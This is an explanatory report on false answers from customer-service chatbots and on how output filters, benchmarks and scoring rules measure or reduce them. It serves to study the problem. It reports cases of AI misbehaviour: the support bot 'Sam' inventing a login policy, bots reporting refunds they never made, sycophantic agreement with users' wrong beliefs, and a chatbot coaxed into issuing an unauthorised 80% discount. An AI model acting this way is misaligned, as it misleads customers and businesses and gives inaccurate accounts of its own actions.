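# False answers from customer-facing language models, and how well output filters catch them

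## What counts as a hallucination when a chatbot serves customers?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, word by word, how a passage is likely to continue. Companies put these models behind the chat windows on their websites and apps, where customers ask about orders, look for something to buy or ask other questions. The replies are nearly always fluent, but some contain false statements that read just like true ones. To catch these, a company can install an output filter, which checks the model's draft before it reaches the customer and can pass, change, label or withhold the answer.

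Customer-facing models work in three roles. A support chatbot answers questions about one company's products, accounts and rules, usually from the company's own documents. Software searches those documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model before it writes. This step is called retrieval, and the whole method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). LinkedIn's support agent, described in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026), writes its replies from support articles in this way. A recommender chooses items for a customer, such as films or boots, and should choose from what the seller offers. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, answers questions on any subject from what the model retained from its training or from web pages it fetches.

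The source for checking an answer depends on the chatbot's role. For customer support, it is the company's documents. For recommendations, it is the product catalogue. Looking up whether a boot exists is easy, but judging whether it suits the customer is much harder. A general assistant that answers from memory gives no source, and if it fetches web pages, they may be wrong.

### Is it true, and does the source support it?

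OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. Plausibility matters because customers can spot gibberish for themselves. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) adds confidence to the definition with the phrase "confident, plausible falsehoods".

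Both definitions concern only truth. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, defines a hallucination more broadly, as output that looks credible but is either factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context the model received. Customer service needs this broader definition, so here a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that is not supported by the source it was given. An answer that the source supports is called grounded.

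In this invented example, the true answer differs from the one the chatbot's source supports. A customer asks a shoe shop's chatbot how long she has to return a pair of boots for a refund. Last Monday the shop cut the period from 30 days to 14, but nobody updated the internal support article that the chatbot works from, which still lists 30.

| The chatbot's answer | Is it true? | Does the article support it? |
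|---|---|---|
| "You have 30 days." | No | Yes |
| "You have 14 days." | Yes | No |
| "You have 60 days." | No | No |

A filter that compares drafts with the article would pass the 30-day answer, which is wrong, and flag the 14-day answer, which is right. There is still a case for flagging the 14-day answer, because the model had no evidence for it and was right only by luck. It may have given that number because many other shops allow 14 days, and the same habit will produce a wrong answer at a shop that allows 28. Once somebody corrects the article, the 14-day answer will be both true and supported by the article.

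The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "factuality hallucination" for text that conflicts with what is known about the world, and "faithfulness hallucination" for text that conflicts with the instructions or material the model received.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and treats factual correctness as a separate matter. In one example, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model asked where the Games took place according to the document hallucinates if it answers "Paris", even though the Games were in Paris. In another, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host. That answer is out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so the paper does not count it as a hallucination. The distinction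 is useful to developers because the two errors need different fixes, but a customer who is told "Tokyo" gets a wrong answer whether or not it counts as a hallucination.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace such disputes to unstated choices. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries may call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering may not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to specify a reference (what counts as the truth for the task) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). Likewise, if the support article and the current refund rules differ, the shoe shop must decide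 which one overrides the other before anyone can mark the chatbot's answers.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that an answer admitting doubt, such as "I don't know", is not a hallucination, because it warns the reader, whereas a confident error gives the reader no reason to check. But when they audited papers from five major research venues with "hallucination" in the title, they found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work had done so.

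Misinformation is false information that reaches the customer, whatever its origin. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US government's standards agency, uses the word for falsehoods that people or systems unintentionally produce or spread, and "disinformation" for deliberate deception. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, an entry in a software-security group's list of the main risks in applications that use language models, names hallucination as a major cause of misinformation but not the only one. The category is still on the group's 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The shoe shop's 30-day answer is misinformation even though the model invented nothing, because it accurately repeated a source that was wrong.

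### The path of an answer

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test built from Korean financial documents, describes a support answer as a function of the conversation so far, the customer's current question and the retrieved passages. A problem with any of these can lead to a false answer. In the boots example, the chatbot could still get the answer wrong even if the support article were up to date.

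The system first has to interpret the customer's question. If she asks "and the other pair?", the meaning depends on something she wrote three messages ago, and the system may lose track of it. The system then retrieves an article, which may be the right one, an old version of it, or a similar article on exchanges that doesn't mention refunds.

Then the model writes a draft. Cho and colleagues sort the possible failures by whether the conversation and passages contain enough evidence to answer. Where they do, a draft can go wrong in four ways:

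- It contradicts the material ("30 days", when the article gives 14).
- It adds something unverifiable, such as free return postage, which the article does not mention.
- It is irrelevant, for instance a correct account of how to exchange the boots.
- It is a false refusal: the chatbot replies that it has no information on refunds, with the article in front of it.

When the evidence is missing, the chatbot should decline to answer, which is a true refusal. A draft that names a refund period anyway is a false acceptance. Cho and colleagues count a false refusal as a hallucination, but Kim and colleagues' definition excludes it, so the two definitions could give different totals for the same log of conversations.

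OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024), a guide for programmers, shows how to build an output filter for a fictional company's support desk. The filter uses an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's answer. The judge receives the company's policy, the chat and the chatbot's draft reply, and scores each sentence 0 or 1 for factual accuracy, relevance, compliance with policy and coherence with the conversation. A sentence that scores 0 on any of the four fails. In one example, the policy allows a full refund within 30 days of the order and a half refund from day 31 to day 60. The chatbot's draft refuses any refund on a shirt because the customer ordered it "in the last 60 days", and the judge gives it 0 for accuracy.

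Another example in the guide shows how easy it is to miss an unsupported detail. The draft offers a full refund "because the shirt was ordered in the last 30 days", and the guide gives it full marks. The draft quotes the refund rule correctly, but the customer in that chat never gives an order date, and the policy could not contain one. A filter for support answers has to check both the rule and the facts of the customer's case.

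Developers train some output filters, called safety classifiers, to recognise harmful content such as threats or encouragement of self-harm. These classifiers do not test whether a statement is true, so they would not flag a false answer like "You have 60 days".

Once a filter flags an answer, the company must decide what to do with it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares deleting the flagged statement, replacing it with text from the source, and having a model rewrite it. Deletion is safe but loses information, while text copied from the source stays close to the evidence but can read awkwardly. The company can also withhold the whole answer and pass the customer to a member of staff.

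The customer sees only the answer, so she cannot tell which sentences came from the article and which the model made up. If "30 days" reaches her, she may post the boots back on day 20 and learn the real rule when the shop refuses the return.

### Abstention, calibration and the hallucination rate

Abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known, can make a large difference to how many falsehoods a model produces. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how much models know about people, places and other entities, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each matched the correct description 38.8% of the time. Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and hallucinated on 30%, while Gemma abstained on under 3% and hallucinated on 58.7%. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions in the same test, and a support chatbot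 that did so would send many customers to the phone queue.

"Hallucination rate" becomes ambiguous once a model can abstain, because people disagree about what to divide the number of false answers by. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, and also reports them as a share of the questions the model answered. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partial answers, to measure how often a model answers wrongly when it cannot answer correctly.

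The choice can change the picture completely. In 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. Those figures yield three different hallucination rates for each model:

| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
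|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions the model answered | 54% | 76% |
| responses that were not correct | 33% | 99% |

All three rows are legitimate measures. A company that wants to know how many of its customers will receive a false answer needs the top row. The middle row applies to a customer who has already received an answer, and there the newer model is wrong more often than right.

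The unit of counting also varies. LinkedIn's engineers count a whole response as hallucinated if it contains any factual claim that they cannot trace to the retrieved content, so a long reply with one untraceable detail counts the same as a reply that is wrong throughout. For recommenders, the out-of-catalogue rate measures the share of recommended items that are not in the seller's catalogue. It leaves out false statements about items the seller does list. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that differences in results across hallucination tests partly reflect differences in definitions rather than methods.

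Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes it as the property that a predictor's probabilities can serve as accurate confidences. If a chatbot is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence will be right. A chatbot can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate, for example if it is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence. A company could use calibrated confidence to decide when the chatbot should abstain.

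### Scoring a filter on 100 answers

A filter needs scores of its own. Imagine 100 draft answers, of which 10 are false and 90 correct, and a filter that sorts them like this:

| | Filter flags | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct answers | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of false answers that the filter flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are false, here 8 of 17, or 47%. More than half of the flagged answers are therefore correct, even though the filter flags only 10% of all correct answers. Precision also depends on how common false answers are. If the company withholds everything the filter flags, customers receive 83 answers, 2 of them false, and miss 9 correct ones.

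Published figures do not always follow this convention. In the code in OpenAI's guardrail guide, accurate answers are the target, so precision is the share of passed answers that are accurate, and recall is the share of accurate answers that pass. By this method, the filter in the table has a precision of 98% (81 of 83) and a recall of 90% (81 of 90), although it lets through two of the ten false answers.

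## Why does a model state a guess as a fact?

In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. The correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. None searched the web or replied that it did not know.

A paper published in *Nature* in April 2026 explains in two parts why models state guesses as facts. Learning to predict text leaves a model with gaps in its knowledge and a tendency to fill them with something plausible. Developers then train the model further to make it more reliable, but they measure progress with tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so the model keeps guessing. The first part is a mathematical proof, while the second is an argument about incentives with less evidence behind it. Three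 of the paper's four authors work or used to work for OpenAI.

### Errors from error-free text

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Some of that text is false, and the model can learn falsehoods from it. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would make errors even if all of the text were true. Their proof compares writing a true answer with recognising one.

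If someone asks for a particular person's birthday, only one of the 365 possible dates is right, but "I don't know" is also a valid answer. In a recognition test on such questions, half of the items could be valid answers from the training text and the other half wrong dates picked at random. The test-taker would have to label each item valid or wrong.

Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every answer it might write. If the probability of an answer is above 1/364 (one divided by the number of wrong answers), the label is "valid". Otherwise it is "wrong". The proof shows that the worse a model does on this test, the more falsehoods it must write:

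**error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the recognition test − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − calibration gap**

For birthdays, the ratio of valid to wrong answers is 2 ÷ 364, or about 0.5%. The calibration gap is close to zero after pretraining. So a model that mislabels 10% of the test items will give a wrong answer to at least 19% of birthday questions.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. Wrong dates make up half of it, so each of the 364 has a weight of 1/728. The model mislabels a wrong date only if it gives that date a probability above 1/364, which is twice the weight. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of false answers as to its error rate on the test. The model can also mislabel the true date by giving it too little probability, in which case the missing probability has gone to other answers, nearly all of which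 are false.

The recognition test is easy when a subject follows patterns, as spelling does. A model learns to tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" and rarely misspells a word. But if a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, no pattern helps the model tell the true date from any other, so it labels dates wrongly about half the time. For a 50% error rate on the test, the formula gives an error rate close to 100% for the birthdays the model states. This makes sense, since a guessed birthday is right about one time in 365.

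### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many facts a model will get wrong in this way. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that are "singletons", meaning they appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, minus small corrections that shrink as the amount of text grows.

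The number of facts a model has seen only once in training helps estimate how many it has never seen. This method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, if many facts appear only once in the training text, this suggests that many more are missing from it.

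The bound is also about as strong as it could be, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton share. They report that later experiments by other researchers largely support the link between singletons and hallucination. The link also fits the everyday experience that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training text.

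A small shop's refund period may appear on only one or two pages of its own website, and a model can't work it out from a general rule, so it is more like an obscure person's birthday than the name of a capital city. A chatbot that answers from memory has little to base its answer on except other shops' policies.

### How far the proof reaches

Assuming error-free training text does not weaken the result, because real text contains mistakes, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise error rates.

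Calibration is a more serious limit. The calibration gap in the formula is the difference between the share of the model's output that has a probability above the 1/364 line and the share of the training text that does. Requiring a small gap is looser than the usual requirement that stated confidence should match accuracy. Pretraining pushes the gap towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. But developers train the model further before customers use it, and that training can widen the gap again. A chatbot that says "I don't know" far more often than its training text did has a large calibration gap, and the formula is then compatible with an error rate of zero.

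Kalai and colleagues concede that the singleton result also fails to explain why models often invent references to books and articles, a well-known kind of hallucination. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear many times, on personal pages, CVs and lists of references. Since few titles are singletons, the bound would predict few errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the errors come from how the model stores information, because a neural network records titles less reliably than a database does.

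A model can also make errors because it is unsuited to its task. In the 1980s and 1990s, language models often predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of", because "She" is too far back. If such sentences are equally often about men and women, the model will complete at least half of them wrongly, however much text it learns from.

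Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier published *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, whose title suggests that the problem has no cure. The new paper attributes hallucination to training and testing rather than to an inherent defect of language models. The two positions are closer than they seem, because the earlier mathematics did not account for a model declining to answer. If "I don't know" counts as a valid answer, a model that always gave it would be useless but would never hallucinate, which shows that a language model need not state falsehoods. A model will always have gaps in its knowledge, but it can avoid false statements about them if it declines to answer at the right moments. The proof does not establish that a model can always tell when to decline, though researchers have found usable signals of uncertainty inside models.

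### Why tests reward a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and zero for any other response, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, and even a worse guess scores better on average than admitting ignorance, as long as it has some chance of being right. Developers use these scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which version of a model to release, so Kalai and colleagues argue that the scoring shapes the product. They compare current models to students who are always taking an exam.

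"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. In WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4, because it does not help the user, while a fair reply containing some hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. They asked the questions once without mentioning the scoring and once with a note that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

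| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the note, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. With the note, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy. For every 100 questions, it gets about 6 more right and 56 more wrong than without it. Its best guesses on the questions it had been declining were therefore right only about one time in ten, so declining them was reasonable. A leaderboard based on accuracy would still show the change as an improvement, from 16% to 22%.

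Web access would not remove this incentive. Search can raise a model's accuracy, but some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. On those questions, a guess still scores at least as well as saying "I don't know."

### Putting the penalty in the question

The traditional remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − L(1 − p) points from answering. That is more than zero only if p is greater than a threshold t:

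**t = L ÷ (1 + L)**

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. A model that is 60% sure should abstain, because it would lose 0.6 points on average by answering (0.6 − 3 × 0.4). A model that is 80% sure should answer, for an average gain of 0.2. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. Examiners can also set a 75% threshold without deducting points, by giving 75% credit for an abstention.

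Many human exams already penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. A single model can then adjust its caution to the penalty, guessing freely in a quiz and holding back when an error would be serious.

They tried this with four leading models of the time on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The table shows the average score per question with a penalty of 1.

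| | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four scored higher when they had the rule in front of them. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero even though the question stated the penalty. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. (The experiment also covered a simple filter that withholds an answer when two attempts disagree.)

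Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. A company could set a confidence threshold for them in the chatbot's instructions, but it would have to decide how serious an error is, and that varies from question to question. A mistake about the colour of a pair of laces matters less than a mistake about a refund. The experiment also changed only the wording of the questions, not the models' training. It shows that models respond at least partly to stated stakes, but it did not test the prediction that different leaderboards would lead developers to build models that guess less.

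One prominent leaderboard has moved some way in this direction. When Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, launched its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, it similarly argued that marking without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models and the laboratories that train them to attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In the October 2026 version of the firm's overall ranking, Intelligence Index v5, a low hallucination rate on that test counts for 5% of the total (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Accuracy on the same test still counts for twice as much, at 10%.

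### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience has 3,000 open-answer questions that models must answer from memory, without a search tool, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The subjects include business, law, health and software engineering. The hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is still a share of the responses that were not correct, not of all answers.

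By this measure, current models differ widely. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

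A company choosing a model also needs to know how often the model gets the answer right. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. With the other published figures, this makes it possible to work out a fuller picture for four models (the percentages are rounded):

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
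|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. It gives more than twice as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, even though it answers more questions correctly than that model too.

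The best model depends on the penalty for an error. With a penalty of 1 point, Fable has a net score of 67, against 54 for Carbon and 46 for Argon. With a penalty of 3, all three score in the low forties. With a penalty of 9, Argon scores about 30 and Fable about −30. These calculations assume that the models would behave the same way if the question stated the penalty, but the SimpleQA results suggest that they would adjust somewhat.

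The spread suggests that guessing is not a fixed consequence of how language models work. All these models learn by predicting text, yet some decline most of the questions they would get wrong, while others answer more than half of them. Differences in how much the models know do not explain this. *AA-Omniscience* reported that on the original 2025 version of the test, which used different questions, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both had 39% accuracy but hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, now has a rate of 8%. The rate also varies with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium. A company can therefore reduce guessing by choosing a different model or setting before it installs any filter, though it may have to accept more unanswered questions. Since the test gives models no documents to work from, a chatbot that can use the company's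 support articles may behave differently.

Developers publish their own hallucination rates, which can differ widely from independent ones. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the figure had changed to 2% about three hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis gives a figure of 50% for the same model. Both 2% and 50% could be accurate if they are shares of different totals. For example, a model that lacks the answer to 4% of ordinary questions and guesses wrongly on half of those is wrong on 2% of all the questions. Customers need to know what each figure is a share of before they can compare them.

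### Does a friendly manner cost accuracy?

Most companies want their chatbot to sound friendly. They can do this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. Some researchers suspect that friendliness itself causes errors, since people also soften the truth when they want to preserve a good relationship.

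Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested this on five models, from the small Llama-8B to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbot's replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They fine-tuned the models on these conversations, then compared the fine-tuned models with the originals on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

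The warm models made more errors on all four tests. The increase was 10 to 30 percentage points according to the paper's summary, but the average across the tests was 7.4 points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so even a 7-point rise is substantial. The gap between warm and original models widened to about 12 points when the user's message expressed sadness.

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran a control. They trained two of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and neutral). The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models also scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8B, which lost nearly 9 points on one test.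 Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that warmth caused the warm models' extra errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree. They argue that the earlier study lacked the most important control, a model trained on the same conversations with the tone left alone. Casual chat is very different from exam-style questions, and a model that trains on a lot of it may get worse at answering them. Shi and colleagues built a larger set of 15,870 conversations and trained three models on it, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the share of correct answers fell in both cases:

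| | Before fine-tuning | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 35% | 44% |

DeepSeek-R1 did better with warm replies than with the originals, so most of the damage to it did not come from warmth. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, warm replies were no worse than the originals for any of the three models. But Llama and Qwen each lost a further 4 points on TriviaQA when the replies were warm, so these results do not rule out some harm from warmth.

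Both studies may be right about their own models. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and two of their three models were small. The cold control that showed little damage used larger models and much less training. Heavy training on chat may harm small models whatever the tone, while lighter training may make the effect of warmth easier to see.

Shi and colleagues then tried a different set of 4,803 training examples, chosen to resemble the tests. They made one version in which every reply was warm and another in which the tone matched the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm where the user was wrong and warm for emotional support. With the warm version, Llama's scores on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA did not fall, but its honesty score fell from 50% to 27% on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats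 as true. All three models scored 7 to 29 points lower on MASK with uniformly warm training than with matched tones. Since both versions used the same questions, the tone of the replies is the most likely cause. Warm training may make a model more likely to contradict what it treats as true, even if its knowledge is intact.

A company that uses somebody else's model is more likely to change the system prompt than to retrain the model, and the evidence on how such prompts affect accuracy is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that prompts asking for warmth also raised error rates, but less, and less consistently, than fine-tuning did. When Shi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to be warm at all times, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%. A prompt to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided the loss and produced the best TriviaQA score of the eight prompts they tried. With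 Llama, the always-warm prompt halved the score on medical reasoning but raised the score on a mathematics test from 39% to 65%, possibly because the longer instructions helped the model to reason. A company could not have predicted these results from the wording of the prompts, so it would have to test its own.

### Short answers and agreeable ones

Companies also like short answers, which could plausibly cause errors too, because they leave less room for exceptions or for an admission of doubt. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, replies were only about a third of a percentage point more accurate for every additional 100 characters. The warm models wrote shorter replies than the originals, but allowing for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The cold models, which had learned to be concise, also lost little accuracy. However, a short reply can fully answer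 most of the questions in these tests, so they are an easier test of brevity than a question about a refund policy with four exceptions would be.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user already believes, does more harm. Ibrahim and colleagues measured it by adding a wrong belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both the original and the warm models made more errors when the user suggested a wrong answer, but the warm models were worse by 11 points. The gap was 12 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Customers who contact a support desk are often annoyed or upset, and many have a firm idea of what the company owes them, so a message like "I've got 60 days to return these, haven't I?" can combine emotion with a wrong belief.

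Instructions do not easily remove the habit. Shi and colleagues tested eight prompts, including one with explicit rules against sycophancy and others that put accuracy ahead of warmth. Their test makes the model choose between agreeing and not agreeing with the user. Even under the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time and Llama 77%.

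## Why do support chatbots misstate their own company's policy, and who is liable?

Software fetches the company's refund rules for each question, so a support chatbot, unlike a general assistant, does not have to rely on its training for them. But errors can still enter at every step between the company's files and the reply.

### How errors get past the documents

Sometimes nobody has written down the answer, or the document that covers it is out of date, like the shoe shop's article on refunds. A company may also have the old and new versions on file together, and the search software may then retrieve the old one unless somebody has labelled or deleted it.

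The search can also miss a document that is there. The software typically cuts documents into passages and picks those closest in meaning to the question. In K-FinHallu, the Korean financial test, each passage has at most 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the model receives ten passages per question. Cutting can separate a rule from its exception, so the model may receive "refunds within 14 days" without "except for boots bought in the sale". A passage can also be close in meaning to the question without containing the answer, as with the shoe shop's article on exchanges. Cho and colleagues used such passages, known as hard negatives, to create questions that the model could not answer from the passages it received.

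Follow-up questions make the search harder because "and the other pair?" gives the software almost nothing to match. Cho and colleagues avoided this problem by searching with a complete version of each question. A live system has to write that version itself, and a mistake there will make it fetch the wrong passages.

The model may merge two policies even when it is given the right passages. Suppose a shop allows 14 days for a refund and 28 days for an exchange. A chatbot that receives both articles might write, "You can return the boots for a refund within 28 days." Refunds and the 28-day limit both appear in the shop's articles, but that limit applies only to exchanges.

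If the passages given to the model do not contain the answer, it may fill the gap with a policy typical of other companies. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) points out that an invented policy looks genuine when it comes through a company's own support channel.

A support chatbot seems to have misstated company policy at Anysphere, the start-up behind the programming assistant Cursor. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that in April 2025 Cursor's customers were logged out when they switched between devices. Some emailed support and received a reply from "Sam", a bot, which described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy that did not exist. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised on Reddit and wrote that the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. By then some users had reported cancelling their subscriptions, though Goldman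 gives no count.

Goldman does not report whether the bot had any documents to search. Better search might not have helped, because the company was still looking for the cause of the logouts and its support articles were unlikely to explain it. The bot should have replied that it did not know the cause and passed the report to a person.

The customer can also introduce the error, since a sycophantic model may accept a false premise even with the correct rule in front of it. Persistence can have a similar effect. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, retells a Reddit post from February 2026 about a small British business. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer a discount and then to keep raising it. At 80% the chatbot produced a coupon code, and the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The chatbot had no authority to give discounts and the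 code did not work, so the owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. (Some bots also report refunds or other actions that they never carried out.)

### What went wrong in a Korean financial chatbot

Companies rarely publish how often their support chatbots are wrong. Cho and colleagues obtained figures from a Korean financial service whose chatbot answers from retrieved documents. In an internal field test, human assessors read 2,265 answers and flagged 960 (42%) as errors. The error category also covered answers that needed trimming, answers based on outdated documents, and poor handling of prompt attacks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions).

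Specialists then inspected 434 of the 960 flagged answers and confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations. To estimate the rate for the whole test, Cho and colleagues assumed that the same share held for the uninspected flagged answers. That gives about 495 hallucinations among the 960, or 21.9% of all 2,265 answers in the test.

The 22% estimate depends on how typical the 434 inspected answers were, and Cho and colleagues do not explain how the specialists chose them. The rate would be 10% if none of the other 526 flagged answers contained a hallucination, and 33% if all of them did. The calculation also assumes that the 1,305 answers the assessors did not flag contained no hallucinations. Some of the messages were prompt attacks, so the test probably does not match an ordinary day's questions. The estimate is reasonable for one chatbot in one test, but it is weak evidence about support chatbots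 in general.

The breakdown of the 224 confirmed cases is more informative:

| Type | Cases | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | 82 | 37% | 73 invented details, 9 subjective opinions |
| False acceptance | 65 | 29% | The chatbot answered although the passages did not contain the answer |
| Contradictory | 45 | 20% | 22 wrong numbers, 11 misunderstood financial terms, 11 inconsistencies, 1 changed qualifier |
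| Irrelevant | 21 | 9% | 10 ignored a condition in the question, 8 drifted off topic, 3 misunderstood the question |
| False refusal | 11 | 5% | The chatbot declined although the passages contained the answer |

Invented details and false acceptances together make up 138 cases, or 62%, so this chatbot more often went beyond the evidence than misread it. The counts do not show why the evidence was missing in the 65 false acceptances. The service may have had no suitable document, or the search may have failed to find it. The counts also have no separate category for merged policies or for false premises that the chatbot accepted.

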